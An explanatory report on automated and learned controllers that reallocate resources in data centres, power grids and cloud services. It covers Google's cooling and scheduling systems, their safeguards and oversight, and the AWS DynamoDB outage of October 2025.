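# Automated control of coupled infrastructure: fast reallocation decisions and how they are overseen

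## What fast reallocation, tight coupling and oversight mean

Data centres allocate computing capacity, power grids allocate electricity, air traffic control allocates airspace and runways, and financial markets allocate money that is ready to trade. All of these resources are limited, and programs do much of the allocating. Such a program, called a controller, repeatedly reads the state of a system and then changes something or recommends a change. Reallocation means moving a limited resource from one use to another. Some controllers reallocate within thousandths of a second, too fast for a person to review each move. The practical questions are then how the program decides, how far the effects of its decisions spread, and what a person can still check or stop.

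### The control loop

All four infrastructures repeat the same cycle of measuring, deciding and acting, but the speed of the cycle and the role people play in it differ.

In a data centre that must keep its power draw under a ceiling, the controller proposed in *Multi-Scale Datacenter Power Modulation* (2026) slows down running programs to absorb a short fluctuation, and changes the state of whole servers when the shift in power looks likely to last. Cutting power too late can trip breakers and help a local fault to spread. On a power grid, a dispatch program compares generation with demand every few minutes and raises the output of one plant while lowering another's. If a storm halves the number of arrivals an airport can take, air traffic planning software works out later departure times for the flights heading there, and a traffic manager accepts or changes them. In a market, a trading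 program posts prices at which it will buy and sell, and moves or withdraws them as trades come in. It reallocates liquidity, the stock of standing offers that lets others trade at once without shifting the price much. The data centre, grid and market programs usually act by themselves, while the air traffic program only advises.

In fixed-rule automation, people write the decision rule and it does not change as the program runs. A learned controller gets its rule, or the model behind the rule, from fitting to data or from trial and error. Chung, Liang and colleagues (2026) used *OpenG2G*, their simulator of data centres attached to a power grid, to compare three controllers that steady the local voltage by changing batch size, the number of requests an AI model handles together. Droop control follows a fixed formula that makes bigger changes for bigger voltage errors. A program trained by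 reinforcement learning found its policy by trial and error on the simulated grid. Online feedback optimization follows a procedure that people wrote, but it counts as learned because the procedure relies on curves fitted to measurements of how batch size affects power, speed and delay. On a small network with one data centre, all three cut voltage violations substantially. On larger networks with two and four data centres, their results differed more, and online feedback optimization held the voltage best. A good result for one kind of controller on a small system is therefore poor evidence about another kind, or about a bigger system.

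A system can also be fast without learning. Nogay (2026) points out in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* that high-frequency trading platforms run faster than any human could intervene, yet many of them follow predefined strategies.

### Tight coupling, and the links between infrastructures

After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow supplied much of the vocabulary for describing how faults spread. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* separates two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan, for example through feedback loops or a component that several subsystems share. Tight coupling means that steps cannot wait or change order, and that the only buffers and substitutes are the ones the designers built in. For controllers, the useful test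 of tight coupling is whether a change in one part reaches another before anyone can step in.

A system can be tightly coupled without being complex, or the reverse. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, the engineers understand the failure but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher is absent, someone finds another. The accidents Perrow describes require both properties. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the staff could have handled any one of the four alone. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. A failure that brings down sound parts of a system is called a cascade.

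Perrow says his theory fits systems such as air transport and banking, and he puts power grids on his chart. But coupling depends partly on design. He notes that air traffic control became more loosely coupled once technology allowed separation rules and narrow lanes.

Researchers in the high-reliability school disagree with Perrow's pessimism and trust in training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation. According to Perrow, Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found the high-reliability theory inadequate, though Perrow is not a neutral source.

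Perrow also limits his claim in a way that matters for interdependent infrastructures. When the year 2000 arrived, computers that mishandled the new date caused many failures, but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that a system may be tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to its neighbours. This evidence is somewhat weak because, as he acknowledges, a great deal of repair and testing had come first and everyone was on the alert. Schulman, in *Preface for Reliability and Risk*, quotes a California emergency manager who had the opposite impression: "These infrastructures are more interconnected than we can imagine."

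Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, distinguished four kinds of link between infrastructures, and a course page from Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions. A physical dependence involves goods, as when a railway and a coal-fired power station each supply something the other needs. A digital dependence (their word is "cyber") involves information, as when a grid relies on computerised remote control. A geographic dependence requires only nearness, as when one explosion cuts a power line and a fibre-optic cable that hang under the same bridge. A logical dependence is any other link, and their example is cheap petrol filling the highways with holidaymakers, where the link consists of many human decisions.

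The same article distinguishes dependency, which runs one way, from interdependency, which runs both ways; Petit and Lewis (2015) quote the definitions in *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies*. Data centres and grids are interdependent because data centres need electricity and grids depend on data centres not disconnecting all at once, as data centres in Virginia did in 2024.

Logical dependence is the loosest of the four types when people make the decisions, as with holidaymakers, but it tightens when a program makes them. CPower (2026), a company that sells flexible electricity demand to grid operators, announced a test in which it passed signals from California's wholesale electricity market to a cluster of AI chips, which completed the response in under 20 milliseconds. This is a vendor's account of its own demonstration, but it describes a link from price to behaviour that once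 ran through people's choices and now had almost no slack. The link is also digital, since the four types overlap. How to measure logical links remains under-explored, according to *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2024).

### Forms of oversight, and the time they need

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe four ways to divide authority between people and AI in critical infrastructure. Under prior approval, a person must accept each decision before it takes effect. They reserve this for high-consequence steps such as restoring service after a failure. Under supervision with override, the controller acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under operating limits, people set bounds in advance that the controller's actions may not cross. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation where people are too slow,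 as in balancing load on a grid within milliseconds, provided that it has safety constraints and a fallback, which is a simpler controller or manual procedure that takes over when the main controller stops. One system may use several of these modes at once. The scheme is a proposal based on standards and crisis research and has not been tested in a trial.

A rate limit is an automatic safeguard that caps how much a controller may change in a given time. A circuit breaker, another automatic safeguard, halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The term comes from electrical wiring, and exchanges use it for rules that stop trading.

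Whether a person's review is worth anything comes down to a race:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The four times on the left must add up to less than the time until the harm is done. Timing starts when things go wrong, which may be well before an alarm sounds. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring the whole time from the onset of unsafe behaviour to its containment. After detection, they write, somebody has to check that the alert is real, interpret it, escalate it, get approval, carry out the containing action and confirm that it worked. Containment can still come too late if a detector fires instantly but floods the control room with false alarms.

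The time on the right-hand side can be very short. A data centre that is training a large AI model pauses at intervals to save its progress, and its power draw drops sharply during the pause, then climbs back. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, in which a 50-megawatt block of one such centre changed its load at 1.9 times its rating per second for about a quarter of a second. This happened without any malfunction and, if the rating is that of the block itself, amounted to about 24 megawatts.

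The table sets that swing beside other decisions and events. The rows for power protection and flight planning give orders of magnitude only.

| Decision or event | Time | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Power protection isolates a fault | milliseconds | choose the thresholds beforehand |
| AI chips answer a market signal (CPower's test) | under 20 milliseconds | set limits beforehand |
| Load swing in an AI training centre (Liu and colleagues) | about 250 milliseconds | limit or schedule the swings beforehand |
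| Power-electronic grid devices adjust (Chung and colleagues) | under a second | set limits beforehand |
| Mechanical grid devices adjust (Chung and colleagues) | up to minutes | override, if already watching |
| Planners revise flight schedules | hours | approve each plan |

Prior approval holds back a wrong decision while someone examines it, but it doesn't help with a disturbance already under way, when the delay itself causes damage. Supervision with override works only if the operator can notice a wrong action and stop it before the damage is done. Rate limits give the operator more time to do this. A controller that may shift 1 per cent of a load per minute needs ten minutes to shift 10 per cent, which is long enough for an attentive operator to notice. A circuit breaker acts without waiting for a person, but somebody has to choose its threshold in advance and may choose badly. All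 of these stops also need a fallback that the staff have practised, or operators will be reluctant to use the override.

### Whether one controller runs several infrastructures

A single learned controller running computing, power, flights and markets together would be an extreme case of tight coupling. No such controller has come to light, nor has any deployed learned controller that clearly runs even two of the four, though one may exist. Plausible places to find an exception include city-wide management platforms, Chinese schemes for scheduling computing and power together, and battery-trading software. Battery-trading software bids in an electricity market and then charges or discharges a battery on the grid, so whether it counts depends partly on whether one considers that market a financial one.

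The nearest documented case is Conductor, the software described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026). It translates signals from power system operators into power caps on chips and changes to the job schedule, so it reads from both the grid and the data centre but acts only on the data centre. It acts rather than just advising, and it is a learned controller if engineers fitted its model of the cluster's power use to data. CPower's test worked the same way. Controlling both infrastructures is easier in simulation. Chung and colleagues built their platform so that one controller can send commands to both the data centre and the grid, although the three controllers they compared changed only batch size, which is on the data centre's side. A list of AI uses in critical infrastructure, drawn up by the research centre CSET around 2024, covered prediction, anomaly detection, chatbots, code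 writing and early agents.

The UK National Infrastructure Commission's *emergent failure in infrastructure systems* describes energy, transport, water and communications as interacting systems that run largely independently. Data centres and the grid have different owners, and a central controller would require both to hand over operating data and the authority to decide. Liu and colleagues think this is often impractical because of privacy, security and commercial secrecy.

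Their own scheme keeps two deciders and passes an operating limit between them. The grid operator works out a number of power schedules $v_1, v_2, \dots$ for the data centres, each of which its model of the grid certifies as safe. The data centre company may then choose any weighted average of them:

$$x = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

Because the grid constraints in the model are linear, any such blend of safe schedules is also safe. The company arranges its computing jobs to fit, then sends back its planned power use and the windows in which the sudden pauses may fall. The operator checks that the grid can cope with them. Neither side sees the other's internal model, and the exchange happens once, without repeated negotiation. So far Liu and colleagues have tested the method only on two model grids. In industry, Nvidia, Google and the start-up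 Emerald AI have formed an alliance to standardise data centres that use less power at peak demand, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA and Google's new coalition wants to speed up AI data center power grid connections* (2026).

The usual arrangement, then, is a set of separately owned controllers that affect one another, and their combined effect can be unsafe even when each stays within its own limits. *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* (2025) cites studies in which data centres that optimise only for themselves harm both the grid and themselves once they take 10 to 20 per cent of its energy. Their share already exceeds 15 per cent on a growing number of grids.

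Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need central decisions, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But complex systems also need local decisions, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of small, odd failures. He found no clear way to have both without a costly redesign. When coupled systems have separate owners, control ends up local more or less by accident, and nobody sees the whole system.

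Failures can also spread without a direct link between controllers if many operators rely on the same AI model or supplier and a single flaw affects all their systems. Thapa and colleagues treat this as a serious route for cascades between sectors but concede that the evidence is thin. Of the 226 sources in their review, 23 dealt with spread from one system to another, and they attribute the shortage to how hard such cascades are to observe.

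## Google's learned controllers for cooling and computing jobs

Google uses learned controllers in its data centres to manage cooling and allocate computing capacity. The controllers act without waiting for approval. Engineers at Google and at DeepMind, its AI laboratory, have published a good deal about how the controllers work. Nearly all the measured results also come from these companies, and no outside check of them is known.

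### Cooling: from advice to direct control

The first version, in 2016, worked by prior approval. It recommended changes to fans, ventilation and other equipment, and managers decided whether to apply each one. Neural networks, which are models fitted to past data, predicted how the changes would affect energy use. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the data centre within its operating limits. DeepMind announced that the program had cut Google's cooling bill by 40 per cent.

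Two years later, in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that the program now applied its settings by itself in several data centres. The operators had suggested this. They had learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Prior approval therefore ended because of the workload, not because events moved too fast for people. The new controller decides every five minutes, which leaves time to read each recommendation, but operators would have 288 to review every day.

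Operators now supervise the controller and can override it. Gamble and Gao report that the energy saving grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. They compared energy use per unit of cooling with records from before the controller took over, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of the gain. They held the controller to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

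### One decision cycle

In each cycle the controller collects readings from thousands of sensors and passes them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The controller drops combinations that would break the operators' safety limits and those it has low confidence in, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. A separate control system at the data centre checks that choice against its own limits before applying it.

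Gamble and Gao give no equations, but Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, published the details of a similar algorithm, BCOOLER, which they built for commercial buildings. In each cycle BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that already obey the limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks, each trained from a different random start, predict what every combination would do over the next 15 minutes. For a combination $a$, let $\mu_c(a)$ be the average of their predictions for some sensor reading, and $\sigma_c(a)$ the standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagree. If the reading must stay below $u$, the combination survives only if

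$$\mu_c(a) + \sigma_c(a) \le u$$

Suppose the water must stay below 45°F. If the networks predict 44.5°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.8°F, the sum is 45.3°F and BCOOLER discards the combination. It normally chooses the remaining combination with the smallest $\mu_E(a) + \sigma_E(a)$, where $E$ is energy use, so disagreement between the networks also makes a combination less likely to be chosen at this step.

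In 5 per cent of cycles BCOOLER explores instead. It picks a combination at random, favouring those with a low $\mu_E(a) - \sigma_E(a)$, so disagreement between the networks makes a combination more likely to be chosen. Without exploration, the networks would learn little about untried settings. Exploration runs uncertain settings on real equipment, but the limits still apply.

Google's controller is learned, but specialists disagree about whether to call it reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because a controller can predict and then optimise without using reinforcement learning.

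### What the safeguards can catch

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but report no tests of them. The second and third columns below are therefore inferences from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | settings whose effects the model cannot predict with confidence | an error the model makes confidently |
| Two-layer verification | a command outside a written limit | a harmful command within the limits |
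| Continuous monitoring | a reading that crosses a limit | a fault that the sensors do not register |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | a violation that monitoring has detected | harm done before detection |
| Smooth transfer between controllers | a sudden jolt to the equipment | the fault that made the transfer necessary |
| Constant contact between cloud and site | a lost connection | bad data on a working connection |
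| Rules as a fallback | failure of the learned controller | failed sensors or equipment that the rules also need |
| Human override | anything an operator notices in time | a slow loss that looks normal |

The two layers of verification are independent only to the extent that their limits and sensors are. If both rely on the same faulty thermometer, the second check will have the same error as the first.

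### Trials against a rule-based controller

Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, tested BCOOLER at two cooling plants. One chilled water for several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. During each three-month trial, BCOOLER and Trane's fixed-rule controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that weather and demand would be similar for both. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

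BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy than the fixed rules on the campus and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use complex. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so they were a fairly strong baseline. The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, perhaps because the controller has fewer options when equipment is near full capacity. The trials alternated days between BCOOLER and the fixed rules, which makes them better evidence than Google's before-and-after figures, although the companies were testing their own product and changed the software during the trials.

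Several of the gaps in the table occurred in practice. The records came from a fixed-rule controller that had used many of the same settings throughout, so they held little information about what other settings would do. Networks trained on them often predicted energy use well from the other readings without using the settings. Ten networks with the same flaw can agree closely, so an uncertainty estimate based on their disagreement could miss it.

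The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one at a cooling load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The team turned a few dozen such relationships into a test and used the combined score as the main criterion for putting a new model into service. To fix the fault, they chose the networks' inputs by hand and trained the networks only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control.

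Writing down the limits was also hard. BCOOLER had to stay within 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. The facility managers could recognise bad situations when they saw them but had never had to list them all in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other, leaving no permitted setting.

BCOOLER also learned to work around a badly calibrated sensor. A master sensor had an upper limit of 45°F, but a chiller's internal sensor read 2°F higher at the same water temperature. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a permitted reading of 45°F on the master sensor. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the master sensor is accurate. If that sensor reads too low, the water is warmer than the limit allows, and a check against the sensor would not detect this.

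BCOOLER's fallback was Trane's rules, which could take over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce a setting. Either side could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and then only Trane could switch it back on. The rules ran the plant every other day, so the fallback stayed in regular use. A permanent installation loses that advantage unless operators schedule days without the learned controller.

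### Cooling control in 2026

The 2016 result still dominates discussion. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's cooling controller as in operation but repeats the 2016 figures. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that data centres increasingly use AI for cooling and report double-digit savings, but warns that the figures are not always comparable and that an operator may learn little from them about another site.

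Google has less and less electricity left to save on cooling. It reports an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for 2025, meaning that cooling and other overheads used 9 units of electricity for every 100 used by its computers. A controller that eliminated all overhead would save about 8 per cent of the total. Google's electricity use reached a record in 2025 because its AI infrastructure grew faster than its efficiency improved, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Most of the electricity goes into computing, so how fully the machines are used matters more than further savings on cooling.

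### Autopilot: memory and processor limits

Google runs its internal programs, called jobs, on clusters with a median size of about 10,000 machines. A scheduler named Borg assigns each job's tasks to machines. Every task has limits on memory and processor time. Borg may kill a task that exceeds its memory limit and may slow down one that exceeds its processor limit. People who set limits by hand therefore ask for more than they need, and the surplus sits idle.

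*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the program Google built to set these limits automatically. The program offers two methods, the first of which follows fixed rules. It takes a statistic of a job's past use, such as the peak or the 98th percentile, giving recent use more weight. It then adds a margin of 10 to 15 per cent, or less for large limits. For memory, a measurement loses half its weight every 48 hours.

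The second method is learned. It runs many simple models side by side, and each model chooses the limit $L$ that minimises a cost:

$$w_o\,o(L) + w_u\,u(L) + w_\Delta\,\Delta(L)$$

Here $o(L)$ measures how often the job's past use went over the limit, $u(L)$ measures how often it stayed under, and $\Delta(L)$ is 1 if the limit would change and 0 if it would not. Google sets the weights $w$ by how much it wants to avoid each of these. The models differ in how quickly they discount old data and in the safety margin they add. For each job, Autopilot picks the model that would have had the lowest penalty on that job's history. With both methods, Autopilot passes the new limit directly to Borg, which applies it.

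Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over a month. Under a hard limit, Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds its memory limit. Under a soft limit, Borg kills the task only if the machine runs short of memory. The last column counts days on which a job lost at least five tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was greater.

| How the memory limit is set | Average share unused | Kills per task per day | Days with serious losses |
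|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, fixed rule | 31% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, learned | 23% | 0.013 | 98 |

The fixed rule alone achieves about two-thirds of the improvement from 46 to 23 per cent, and it kills fewer tasks than the learned method. The learned method wastes less memory and causes slightly fewer serious losses. Google accepts the extra kills because most jobs run many copies of a task, and the remaining copies take over the work.

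The groups were not randomised, because many job owners chose whether to use Autopilot. To reduce that problem, the team also followed 500 jobs that switched from manual limits to Autopilot. Their average unused share fell from 75 to 20 per cent, and their idle memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. This sample is also biased, because it includes only jobs that switched successfully.

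Autopilot makes too many decisions for people to approve each one. Owners of 10,000 jobs with manually set limits made 334 changes in a month, which would take one person about a month at half an hour per change. Autopilot changes limits a few hundred times as often, so reviewing its changes at the same pace would take a few hundred people working full time.

Changing a task's limit can also disturb other jobs. If the limit rises and the machine has no room, Borg evicts lower-priority tasks, which move to other machines and may displace tasks of even lower priority there. Google had earlier cut the number of priority levels to dampen these small cascades, and the cost formula's penalty for changing a limit also helps dampen them.

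People review the method instead. Engineers first run a new version on recorded data, then run it beside the live system, logging its recommendations without applying them. Next, they let it control jobs for a small fraction of users in one cluster. Finally, they roll it out one cluster at a time, several hours apart, and can reverse the rollout if something looks wrong. At every early stage, they look closely at the jobs it handled worst, because good averages can hide a bug.

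Autopilot can make faults harder to trace. One team blamed Autopilot when their job kept running out of memory, and took several weeks to discover that their own program was writing to the wrong place in memory.

In 2020 Autopilot managed jobs that accounted for over 48 per cent of Google's resource use. Its fixed rule directly inspired a similar tool in Kubernetes, widely used open-source software for running programs on clusters. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google then went beyond setting limits by predicting the peak use of whole machines, so that it could promise more capacity than each one had. The paper reports 10 to 16 per cent more usable processor capacity on the machines where Google deployed this.

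### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

Borg also assigns each job to a machine. When a machine runs out of processor capacity, new jobs can't use any memory it still has free. Google calls such leftovers stranded resources.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google found a better rule for this choice. The AlphaEvolve system uses large language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. For scheduling, the search began with the rule already in use, and the evaluator was a simulator fed with past records of Google's data centres. Engineers then tested the resulting rule on recent data not used in the search and rolled it out to all of Google's machines.

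The rule fits on one line. Let $c$ be the processor capacity a job needs divided by what the machine has free, and $m$ the same fraction for memory. The machine's score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and, other objectives aside, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines where the job takes a small share of the free space. The last two add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when $c = m$, so they favour machines where the job uses up both resources evenly.

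Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 10 cores and 40 gigabytes free has $c = m = 0.2$ and scores −2.4. Another with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free has $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, and scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine. It would have left the second with 72 gigabytes of free memory but only 2 free cores to use it.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. This is the company's own figure for the gain over its previous rule, so another company's gain could be quite different.

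The rule was learned through a trial-and-error search, but it does not change while it runs. This makes prior approval possible again, because engineers can approve the rule instead of each placement. An engineer can read the formula and see that it ignores who owns a job and what time it is. The formula also divides by $c$ and $m$, so a job that requested no memory would need separate handling. This review happens before the first decision, so it does not have to keep pace with later ones. Google's engineers preferred the rule to one from deep reinforcement learning partly because it was easier to interpret, debug and predict, and partly because it performed better.

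Dan Fuenffinger, a data centre operator whom Gamble and Gao quote, praised the cooling controller for the opposite reason: "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." But each improvement changes the controller, so its last review goes out of date. People can review the scheduling rule by reading it carefully, but Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER's networks every day and so had to rely on automatic tests.

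Engineers cannot tell from reading the formula how its placements will add up across a cluster, or whether it will still suit the jobs Google runs next year. They need simulation and continued measurement for that. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking would waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine without room for it.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that algorithms from the system are used in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. Google Cloud was still citing the 0.7 per cent figure in December 2025. Outside Google, *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025) used language models in a similar way to evolve a scheduler for virtual machines. This was an experiment on recorded requests from Huawei's cloud, not a deployment, and it took 200 to 300 rounds of about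 two minutes each, or about seven to ten hours.

Other companies can now do this on live systems. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Google Cloud describes a process in which customers write a scoring function, let AlphaEvolve optimise the code against it, and deploy the result directly into production. Customers need to review the scoring function as carefully as the code. If the function rewards full machines but ignores how quickly jobs recover when a machine fails, AlphaEvolve may produce code that leaves too little spare capacity for recovery.

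## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fixed-rule automated system failed during a routine update at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The failure affected banks, airlines and trading apps. AWS describes the system as a planner that writes plans for distributing network traffic and enactors that apply them, and mentions no learned model. The system reallocated traffic without prior approval, just as Google's Autopilot reallocates memory.

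Two accounts of the outage come from inside the company. AWS published its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) within days. Craig Howard, an engineer on the team responsible, later gave a conference talk, and Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains an automatic transcript of it. No outside investigation of the logs is known. Times below are in Pacific Daylight Time, which AWS used. Local time at the data centres in Northern Virginia was three hours later.

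### How AWS directs traffic to its database

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS rents to customers and that many other AWS services use to store records. Hundreds of load balancers spread requests across its servers.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name into the numeric address that a computer needs to open a connection. Computers and networks store recent answers for a while, so a change to a DNS record may not reach them immediately.

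AWS moves traffic between load balancers by changing which addresses DNS gives out and how often. The Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and regularly writes a plan, which lists load balancers and gives each a weight. DNS gives out the address of a load balancer with a weight of 200 about twice as often as that of one with a weight of 100. Three Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, then write the plan into Route 53, AWS's DNS service. They all do the same work so that updates continue if one fails. Before changing an endpoint (a name customers use to reach DynamoDB), an Enactor has to take a lock that blocks the other two. If another Enactor already holds the lock, the Enactor waits and tries again.

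AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for services like DynamoDB and updates them frequently, so nobody could approve each change.

### How a stale check emptied the address record

A race condition is a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. This one required a delay, an out-of-date check and a clean-up. The plan numbers below are illustrative.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks, once, that it is newer than the last plan applied. It is, so A starts working through the list of endpoints.
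2. A repeatedly finds the lock taken. The three Enactors normally share such delays about equally, but this time A loses several times in a row and waits longer and longer.
3. The Planner keeps writing plans, and Enactor B applies plan 145 to every endpoint.
4. A finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main endpoint in the region and overwrites plan 145 with plan 110. Its check has gone stale, because plan 110 was the newer plan when A checked but is not when A writes.
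5. B has meanwhile started the routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one B has just applied. It deletes plan 110, which is now live, and the main endpoint's address record is left empty.

The lock could not prevent this because it controlled only which Enactor could write, not which plan it wrote. If A had repeated its check in the same step as the write, it would have detected that its plan was out of date.

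The next update should have repaired the record soon afterward. But each update also had to set a rollback record, which points to the plan that was live just before the update so that an operator can return to it quickly. Route 53 makes both changes or neither. Since the live plan no longer existed, the code had nothing to point the rollback record at, and every update failed. The two spare Enactors failed in the same way because they ran the same code and needed the same missing plan. Engineers had to restore the record by hand.

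Gergely, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*, complained that AWS's summary did not explain why one Enactor had slowed down or why a clean-up would delete live records. Howard answers most of this in his talk. The slow Enactor kept losing the lock, though he does not say why the same one lost each time, and the clean-up existed because AWS worried about running out of DNS records. Gergely also writes that the Planner sped up just before the failure, but AWS says in its accounts only that it continued to produce plans. Howard adds that the race would never have surfaced if the system had generated fewer plans, and that most plans came from changes that could have waited.

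Approving each plan in advance would probably not have prevented the outage. Plan 110 was sound when the Planner wrote it, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject it. The damage came from the order in which two programs acted. An operating limit, such as a rule against any change that leaves the main endpoint with no addresses, would have worked better.

### From the database to the servers

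At 11:48 PM, new connections to DynamoDB in the region began to fail. DNS still responded to queries without an error, but the responses contained no addresses.

The failure spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical machine that hosts these servers and renews it through a check every few minutes. EC2 will not start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so they failed, and leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. Virtual servers that were already running stayed up.

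Engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 AM, and the lease manager then tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they could finish. The lease manager put the failed attempts back in the queue, which kept the queue too long for the next attempts to succeed. AWS calls this congestive collapse, a state in which the system is fully busy but completes no useful work.

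The condition is simple to write down. If $N$ attempts are waiting, the manager handles $r$ of them per second and an attempt expires after $T$ seconds, then a new attempt succeeds only if

$$\frac{N}{r} < T$$

AWS gives no figures, but suppose the manager handles 50 attempts per second and each attempt expires after 300 seconds. The manager can then cope with a queue of up to 15,000. With 20,000 waiting, a new attempt takes 400 seconds to reach the front and has expired by then. Restoring DynamoDB repaired the original fault but did not shorten the queue, so somebody had to reduce the number of waiting attempts, $N$, to end the collapse.

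AWS had a similar problem in 2015. According to Fortune (2015), DynamoDB servers took themselves offline when they could not get answers from an internal service in time, and their repeated requests kept that service overloaded. Staff had to pause the requests before they could add capacity and restart the service. A difference in how quickly two services adapt can be enough to start such a build-up. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes an experiment in which AWS's Lambda service, which runs code on demand, adapted promptly to a change in load, while DynamoDB rejected some requests. Lambda retried them, and DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise.

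### Health checks that removed working machines

By 5:28 AM the lease manager had recovered and new virtual servers were starting again. Each one needed network settings before it could communicate. Network Manager, the program that distributes these settings, had a large backlog, so the new servers remained unreachable.

This caused errors in another safeguard, a separate system that checks the health of the machines in Network Load Balancer, a service that customers use to spread traffic over their own servers. The system removes machines that fail its checks. It was bringing new virtual servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The system removed machines from DNS after a failed check and restored them after the next successful one.

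All this switching put extra load on the checking system and delayed its checks. The delays then triggered automatic failover, which takes a whole availability zone (a separate group of data centres) out of DNS. If an application runs in three zones, each half loaded, and failover removes one, the other two run at 75 per cent of capacity. If it removes two, the last zone has to carry 150 per cent of its capacity, and connections fail. AWS warns customers in its guidance about a related feedback loop, in which health checks remove overloaded machines and so overload the rest.

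At 9:36 AM engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought back all the healthy capacity and ended the connection errors. The health checks were also fixed-rule automation and followed their rules correctly, but a failed check was no longer good evidence that a machine was broken.

### How long diagnosis took

The deletion removed all of the endpoint's addresses at once, so no operator could have intervened before it caused harm. Supervision with override could only shorten the outage.

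| Fault | Trouble began | First identified | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty DynamoDB address record | 11:48 PM | 12:38 AM | 2:25 AM |
| Collapse of the lease manager | 2:25 AM | not stated | 5:28 AM |
| Health checks removing sound capacity | 5:30 AM | 6:52 AM | 9:36 AM |

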